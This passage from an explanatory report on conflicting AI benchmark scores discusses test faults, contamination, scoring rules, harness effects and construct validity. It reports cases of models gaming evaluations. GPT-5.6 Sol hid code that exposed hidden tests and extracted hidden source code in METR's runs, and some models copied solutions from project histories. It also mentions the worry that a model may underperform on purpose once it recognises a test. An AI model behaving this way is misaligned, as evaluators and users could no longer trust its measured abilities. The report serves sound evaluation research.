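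Tests that check too little cannot account for all the extra passes, since there are only about 30 such tests when at least 56 are needed, or 69 when at least 105 are needed. The model must also have passed some tasks whose main fault is rejecting correct answers. Such a pass can be legitimate. For example, if a hidden test requires a function to have a particular name, most correct answers fail, but one that happens to use that name passes. A model may infer the name from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have seen the finished software.

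The last two rows show that broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise. Even under the assumptions least favourable to the newer model, its score on the remaining tasks is at least twice the older one's. This calculation treats the 445 tasks that passed OpenAI's filter as sound, though no one reviewed them as closely. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been better at finding tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones.

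The faults an audit finds depend on how the test items were selected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that models often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500-task benchmark. Applying the 59.4% rate to the remaining tasks would be a mistake, because models usually pass them.

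Tests can also accept wrong answers. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests. They approved only 68% of the original human solutions, but after adjusting for this, their approval rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected changes had passed without fixing the bug, which is a fault in the tests. Others worked but were badly written. The tests were never meant to check style, so those rejections reflect a different standard of success rather than a faulty test.

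When two scores conflict, the kind of fault in the tests suggests which score to doubt, because tests that reject right answers lower a score and tests that accept wrong ones raise it. The best check is to recalculate both scores using only the tasks that reviewers consider sound. Suppose a model scores 52% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, where 20 tests reject every answer and 10 accept every answer. Ten of its 52 passes came from the tests that accept everything, so it passed 42 of the 70 sound tasks, or 60%. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants leaderboard publishers to report a second score of this kind, along with the results of audits and of checks for leaked answers.

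### Contamination and changed versions

Contamination occurs when a model has access to test questions or answers that it should not have. The best-known route is training data, since popular benchmarks and discussions of them are all over the internet. Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its model rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories. Leaks during the test are easier to deal with, because the evaluator can delete the history and run the test again.

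Contamination during training is harder to prove, because a model that remembers an answer can produce the same code as one that works it out. Evaluators can compare a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ended. A drop on the newer tasks suggests contamination if those tasks are no harder. Either kind of contamination can create a conflict when only one of two benchmarks has leaked, and the higher score is then suspect.

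Two evaluations can also use different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%. On all 500, its score could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed the 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. Omitting this many tasks can explain a gap of three points between evaluations, but not one of fifteen.

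After a large revision, scores from the old and new versions of a benchmark should be treated as results from two different benchmarks unless some models have been run on both. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of programming and research tasks with a new version (METR, 2026). It increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. It also moved to different software for running the tests. The results for most models shifted somewhat, but METR ran the new version on 14 models it had measured before, so readers can compare old and new results for the same model.

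### One set of runs, three scoring rules

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example of how much the scoring rule can matter. METR calculated all the conflicting figures itself.

METR reports its results as time horizons, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators run the model six times on each task and fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

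One simple curve of this type is p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR uses automated searches to find possible cheating, and human reviewers then check the runs they flag.

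METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules for those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The scoring rule accounts for the whole difference between METR's figures of 11.3 and 71 hours, because both come from the same runs. The overlap between the first two intervals doesn't mean the difference is due to chance, since an interval shows how far a figure might move with other tasks and other runs.

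The estimated time horizon can depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose the model makes 12 attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in six. Its success rate is 3 / 12, or 25%, if cheating counts as failure. The rate is 3 / 6, or 50%, if the cheating runs are excluded, and 9 / 12, or 75%, if they count as successes. Under these three rules, the 50% time horizon would be below ten hours, about ten hours and above ten hours, respectively.

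The curve then magnifies the difference. If the curve falls slowly, with b at 0.5, raising the success rate on ten-hour tasks from 45% to 60% moves the horizon from about 7 hours to about 22. In a March discussion of its methods, METR (2026) reported using about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation to tasks at least nine times as long as any that METR used.

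METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, because the result depended too heavily on how well it detected cheating and how it handled the runs where cheating occurred. Discarding those runs left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for that figure reaches 11,400 hours. The 270-hour figure is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so the cheating rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

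Each scoring rule tests a different capability claim. Counting cheating as failure tests whether the model completes tasks of a given length without cheating, under METR's conditions. This is the claim that matters to someone who needs work they can use. But this rule may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated comes closest to the conditional claim that Harding and Sharadin favour, about how often the model succeeds when it is really trying to do the task. But the model does not cheat at random. If it cheats mostly on tasks that it would otherwise fail, removing those runs leaves an unusually easy set of tasks and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

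Counting cheating as success tests whether the model can get a task marked as complete by any means. A safety team might care about this, since a model that can fool an automated checker could do the same outside a test. But the resulting score is poor evidence of programming skill, so it doesn't support the claim that "GPT-5.6 Sol can do 270-hour software projects".

A comparison between models needs to apply the same scoring rule to all of them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Comparing its 270-hour figure with theirs would have reversed that order only by rewarding one model for cheating. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more precise than the estimates of each model's time horizon. According to METR (2026), this is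 because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which is also the principle behind the paired test.

METR still reached a conclusion about safety, but it had to use other evidence. Scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

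The claim that the model completes about half of METR's five-hour tasks is more modest than any of the three estimates, and better supported. The choice of scoring rule does not undermine it, because the lowest figure in either published interval is five hours and counting cheating as success only raises the horizon. The claim would be in doubt only if METR had missed a lot of cheating on the shorter tasks, because all three rules count an undetected exploit as an honest success.

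## Tracing the disagreement to the harness and the elicitation

When neither chance nor the scoring rule explains a conflict, the next thing to check is how the evaluators ran the model. In a case from September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a nonprofit that designs reasoning tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses. The games and the scoring rule were the same, but Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

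### The games and the efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move, and the game then waits for the next move. Players must experiment to learn what the keys do and how to win. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

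There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier.

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. The human baseline for a level, h, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the model completes the level in a actions, its score for the level, as *VISTA* (2026) sets out the official formula, is

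min(1.15, (h / a)²).

An unfinished level scores zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit, because the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished.

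Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, and a model finishes the first three in 20, 40 and 25 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.64, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64) / 15, or 23%. If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 6 / 15, or 40%.

The score therefore combines how far a model gets with how few actions it uses. A model could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on the levels it finishes but not finishing some of the later ones. A score below 100% can still match or beat a typical person's, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete the level. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games.

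### What each harness keeps

A language model has no access to earlier requests unless software includes them in the new one. In a long game, roughly every move is a new request. Models like Astra also produce private reasoning before they reply, which the developer usually hides from outside users. The harness determines how much of the earlier moves and reasoning the model can use on its next turn.

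After each action, the Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning and carries forward only the notes the model wrote in its visible reply. The prompt in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper tells the model that "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

The harness could also lose older moves. OpenAI found in July that the harness discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 grids, while one level of a public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions.

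The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, though ARC Prize cannot read that reasoning. When a conversation gets too long, the harness uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version instead of deleting it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these features are documented and any developer using OpenAI's service can switch them on.

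### Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each combination of harness and reasoning effort on the semi-private games. The last column below is the difference between the two scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
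| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, max and high respectively. At max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap is nearly the same. With 55 games, a cautious estimate of the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. The gap is more than five times that, so luck cannot explain it. The Provider Adapter's runs also cost less at every effort level, so its higher score didn't come from spending more.

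On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and took much less time. The comparison covered the public and semi-private games, so there were 480 combinations in total if ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six effort levels. Astra must have solved nearly all of them with the Provider Adapter to score so highly, which means it solved only about a third with the Standard harness. Its lower scores there probably come mostly from games it never finished, and less from wasted moves in games it did finish. This fits ARC Prize's observation that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

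How much reasoning effort matters depends on the harness. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points with the Standard harness but by only 3 with the Provider Adapter. The 3-point range doesn't establish that effort makes no difference when the model keeps its reasoning, because it amounts to less than two games, at 1.8 points each, and the scores are already too close to 100% to improve much.

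Other measurements could reveal an effect that the score misses. At max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but the caps in the scoring formula give it almost no credit for this. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions to distinguish runs with equal scores. Astra's costs with the Provider Adapter also fell steadily as effort rose, from $23,457 at none to $17,332 at max, so effort did change something about how it played.

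The oddest result in the table is that, with the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does some of that work in private and loses it. Comparing the notes from the two settings would test this. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is only about 2.2 standard errors on the same cautious estimate and stands out partly because it is the strangest of many possible comparisons.

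The effect of the harness thus varies with effort level; it is 36 points at max effort and 81 at low effort. Part of that variation is inevitable, because when one column stays near 100%, the gap shrinks as the other column rises.

### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after ARC Prize tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a score of 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff examined some of the attempts and saw the model working out each game from scratch on every turn. They then retained the model's private reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

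The experiment shows that the two settings together matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes, because OpenAI reports no score for either one alone. It does describe what it noticed after each change. With its reasoning retained, the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies, and compaction then helped it preserve what it had learned. The 25 points might come almost entirely from one setting or might require both, and only a test that also runs each setting alone could show which. OpenAI also measured its history limit in tokens, where ARC Prize had used characters. It considers the two limits nearly equivalent because its models read each grid cell as one token.

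The official 7.8% does not belong in this comparison, because it comes from the semi-private games. *Schema* (2026) explains that ARC Prize does not release those games for general research, so OpenAI probably had to use the public ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games alone affects the score. On the public games, the change in settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9. Anyone who starts from 7.8% instead gets a factor of 4.9 and credits the settings with an improvement that comes partly from easier games.

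Press reports also compared scores from different harnesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on ARC Prize's official test. The models, the games and the harnesses all differ, so the two scores do not show which model plays better. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the change of harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

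OpenAI's result also casts doubt on an earlier explanation of why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that had scored below 1%. The models often identified what a single action did but not how the game worked. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Breakout and completed levels without learning anything they could use on the next one. GPT-5.5 kept switching between guesses about what sort of game it was playing.

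ARC Prize treated these as weaknesses in the models. But any player that lost its reasoning after every move, however capable, would probably make some of the same mistakes. OpenAI did not publish a score for GPT-5.5 with the new settings, so the harness is only a possible explanation for that model's failures. Replays are good evidence of how a model went wrong, but another run is needed to find out whether it would go wrong with a different harness.

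### Whether to compare models under neutral or production settings

ARC Prize says its two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, with each model responsible for its own notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels the conditions for each.

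OpenAI holds that people comparing models should rely on tests that use production settings, meaning those in its own products. It trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In its view, the Standard harness tests a model under conditions that it was not trained for and that most users never encounter. OpenAI's interest in settings that raise its scores does not make this argument wrong.

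Production settings differ between companies and change over time. If a company improves the software that summarises old messages, the model's score may rise even though the model is the same. A customer who uses the model through older or third-party software may get performance closer to the Standard result.

ARC Prize's approach has its own problem, because the same interface can handicap some models more than others. The Decoder suggests that ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% from using its newer interface, according to Epoch AI. On tau-bench, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common standard one.

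The comparison with people does not clearly favour the Standard harness either. Human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user. He sees "a potential parity issue" when each company's model runs with different settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and cost are clear. Both sides therefore accept that a model may use its developer's general memory features, but they still disagree about which result should be the basis for comparing models.

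That disagreement is partly about what counts as the model. Under the policy in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a model may use tools that its developer runs behind the interface, because outsiders cannot see what happens there. If OpenAI built the same memory into its own servers so that it worked without any special setting, ARC Prize would have to treat it as part of the model, though the computation might be identical. The paper predicts that good ideas from harnesses will move into commercial models this way. As Harding and Sharadin hold, the boundary is largely a matter of convenience. A firm that always uses Astra's memory features can ignore the boundary, while a researcher comparing a new model with an old one needs to keep those features fixed.

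The results give different verdicts on different capability claims.

| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict from the results |
|---|---|
| It can finish nearly all the semi-private games at about human efficiency if it keeps its reasoning and compacts its history | Supported at every effort level |
| It scores about 63% at max effort when it keeps only its own notes | Supported |
| It reaches the human baseline with either harness | False, since its best Standard score is 62.7% |
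| More reasoning effort improves its score | Supported with the Standard harness from low effort upwards; undecided with the Provider Adapter |
| It plays much better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Supported by the Standard scores of 62.7% and 7.8% |
| It can learn any new skill as efficiently as a person | Unsupported |

The last claim is ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Even a perfect score would not establish that claim, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and many real tasks have neither. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI.

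### Later models on the leaderboard

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. The list has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not name the harness. That column also includes the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July, before ARC Prize began publishing Provider Adapter results. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either harness, so readers should check which harness produced each result before comparing rows.

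*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the foundation's December announcement, gives separate Standard scores. Fable 5.2's Provider Adapter score in the table below comes from ARC Prize's list. That figure is presumably from the Provider Adapter harness because it is well above the model's Standard score.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
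| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

If these second-hand figures are right, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with one harness and Fable 5.2 with the other. That reversal is weaker than it looks, because the lead with the Provider Adapter amounts to little more than one game, and the 11-point gap between the same two models with the Standard harness could be due to chance with only 55 games. Gemini 4 Argon's Standard score is far enough below Fable 5.2's that chance is an unlikely explanation. The Standard harness can therefore still distinguish between some leading models, while the Provider Adapter scores are too close to the maximum to do so.

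The Google and Anthropic results also count against one criticism of Astra's score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. Rivals cannot run their models on OpenAI's memory system, but ARC Prize can test those models with their own comparable features.

### When the harness does part of the task

Both of ARC Prize's harnesses leave the model to solve the games, but some other harnesses contribute more to the solution. The extreme case is a program that uses no model and scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made. ARC Prize published it to show how little scores on those games can mean.

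Most harnesses are harder to classify. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which is separate from the official results, includes OPINE-World, a system that scored 78.4% on the public games. One agent plays the game while another writes and tests a program that imitates it, and the system uses that program to plan. The models write the program and play the game, but a person chose the strategy of building a simulation, and working out how to approach an unfamiliar game is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

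ARC Prize had researchers develop harnesses on three public games and then tried them on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, lets the model write code to search its record of past moves. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game TR87, but in BP35 the model scored 0% with and without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not. These two examples do not quite support that, because by the paper's own account neither game was among the three the designers had, and the harness still worked very well on one of them. It is safer to conclude that a score from a few games is weak evidence of how a specialised harness will do on the rest.

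Credit is even harder to assign when the model makes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a protected space to run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no such help. That is right for comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote the maze solver itself, so a firm that would give it a computer anyway has good reason to count solving the maze as something Astra can do.

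Evaluators can find out how much a harness contributes by running it on tasks its designers have never seen, or by keeping the harness and substituting a much weaker model. If the weaker model scores 85% where the stronger one scored 90%, the harness probably accounts for most of the score, or else the tasks are easy enough for either model.

A claim about Claude Opus 5 from Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building agents, raises all these issues. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.95% with the vendor's harness, compared with an official 30.16%, and attributes the difference to the harness. But the vendor's run covered 25 games, the size of the easier public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private games. The harness also let the model search files and run scripts, and the model wrote 734 scripts.

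The makers describe this harness as the same minimal one developers use every day. That description is hard to accept in full, because the code they show uses PRO-LONG's tools and includes an instruction to save moves in the game's own format. Chollet's rule against harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark would probably exclude it.

The claim may still be true of the public games. The makers have published their code, so others can repeat the run, and TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. But both companies have products to promote, so until someone independent checks the result, it is plausible but unconfirmed that Opus 5 can achieve it with these tools on the public games. The result is not evidence that the official 30.16% is wrong, or that a similar harness would raise that score by 70 points.

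### Low scores from weak elicitation

The harness also affects scores outside games. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI thinks the choice of harness has the largest effect on overall performance on that benchmark, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it.

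Under-elicitation means that the model could score higher with better elicitation. It is reasonable to suspect this when a low score is out of line with the model's other results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was, but the run records often provide better evidence. They may show the model repeatedly solving the same part of the problem, losing information it had earlier, or stopping mid-answer because it reached a length limit. Evaluators should also compare their settings with the ones the developer recommends.

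Evaluators may also lack the time to test a model at its highest effort setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because time was short. Moving from high to max effort added about 8 points to Astra's Standard score. Opus 5 might have gained less or nothing, but its 30.16% is not necessarily the best it could do with that harness.

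Trying harder to elicit a good result brings the opposite risk. TNW reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. The best of many scores is always partly luck, but trying 20 prompts is still a sensible way to investigate an existence claim. The evaluator needs to report how many prompts they tried and test the best one on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

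Further training is also a form of elicitation, and running models in the same harness does not equalize it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically level with Anthropic's Fable 5, but on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 30.2%, compared with about 20% for models of Fable's class. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says that Opus 5's results are consistent with training on this genre of game, but Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

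A low score could also mean that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, a worry that thezvi raises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Which score to use therefore depends on the question. Suppose a model finds 30% of the security flaws in a set of programs with a standard harness and 70% with a product that anyone can buy. A regulator worried about misuse should plan for at least 70%, while a researcher comparing the model with a rival that has only a standard-harness score should use the 30%.

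## Testing whether the benchmarks measure the same ability

If scores from two benchmarks still disagree after evaluators have ruled out chance, faulty test items and weak elicitation, the benchmarks may be measuring different abilities under the same name. This could explain the data-analysis example, in which a model scored 88% on multiple-choice questions about a printed table and 35% on written reports from untidy files.

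Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. A benchmark can therefore be valid for one claim and doubtful for another. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems, but they are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning in general.

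### The evidence that benchmark makers provide

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities. When two benchmarks conflict, it may well be that nobody has checked whether their results should agree.

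The choice of test items can also narrow what a benchmark measures. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was easiest to get. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam often used to test models, is written for students without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

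The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two experts read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Neither limitation is enough to explain the shortage of comparisons between benchmarks.

### A matrix of abilities and formats

To check whether two tests measure the same thing, researchers usually give both to many people or models and calculate the correlation between the scores. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

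Tests of the same ability should correlate highly with each other (convergent validity) and less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history test as with another mathematics test, there is little reason to think it measures anything specifically mathematical.

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different abilities. The part of a score that comes from how something is tested, rather than what is tested, is called a method effect. For example, some models are good at eliminating implausible options, which raises their scores on multiple-choice tests of any subject. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed separating the two influences by measuring at least two constructs, each with at least two methods,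 and arranging all the correlations in a table.

In an invented example, many models take tests of law and programming. Each subject has a multiple-choice test and a test with written answers that another AI model marks.

| | Law, choice | Law, written | Programming, choice | Programming, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, choice | (0.89) | | | |
| Law, written | 0.64 | (0.89) | | |
| Programming, choice | 0.44 | 0.19 | (0.89) | |
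| Programming, written | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.64 | (0.89) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which estimate how consistent each test is with itself. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* points out that these are not ordinary correlations, since any set of scores correlates with itself at exactly 1. Reliability limits how strongly different tests can correlate. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measured the same ability, so a low correlation between benchmarks may just reflect noise.

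The tests show convergence, because the two law tests correlate at 0.64 despite their different formats, and so do the two programming tests. They also discriminate between the subjects, because 0.64 is higher than any correlation between a law test and a programming test. Those cross-subject correlations show the method effect, since they are 0.44 when the format is the same and 0.19 when it is different.

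A simple model produces these numbers. Let the ability account for 64% of the variance in each score, the format for 25% and chance for 11%. Let the two abilities correlate at 0.3, and assume that skill at one format is unrelated to skill at the other or to either ability. Then:

- Same ability, different format: 0.64
- Different ability, same format: 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.44
- Different ability, different format: 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.19

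If the 0.64s and the 0.44s were swapped, the tests would group by format instead of subject. Someone who saw only the two multiple-choice tests would then find a correlation of 0.64 and might conclude that law and programming depend on much the same ability.

Researchers need a theory of how abilities are related to know how strongly two of them should correlate, because the matrix does not specify this. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes such a theory from research on human cognition, in which reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, its results would not fit that theory.

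Such a mismatch could equally mean that a theory of human minds does not fit language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes how Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the results of 591 models into abilities from the same theory but could not find an acceptable fit.

### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to benchmarks already in use. They ran 53 models on 17 benchmarks of capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 benchmarks of safety concepts, such as bias and privacy. Nobody had designed these benchmarks to fill a matrix, and many combinations of concept and format were missing, so the researchers gave the same label to benchmarks with similar stated aims. For every pair of benchmarks, they calculated the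 Spearman correlation, which compares how the two benchmarks rank the models rather than the exact scores.

They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, a large earlier study. Three models are very few for such a comparison, but the answers showed that models were losing marks for format. On bAbI, for instance, the instructions called for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

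Benchmarks with the same capability label generally ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well. Apart from summarization, the average correlation was the same to two decimal places in both cases. The summarization exception is doubtful because its two benchmarks were the only ones scored with ROUGE-2, a measure of word overlap, and that scoring method could explain the difference.

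Safety labels had the opposite problem. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same safety label was 0.29 lower than between benchmarks with the same capability label. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

Rankings ignore which questions each model got right, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that marked each answer simply right or wrong. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

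1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If θ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%.

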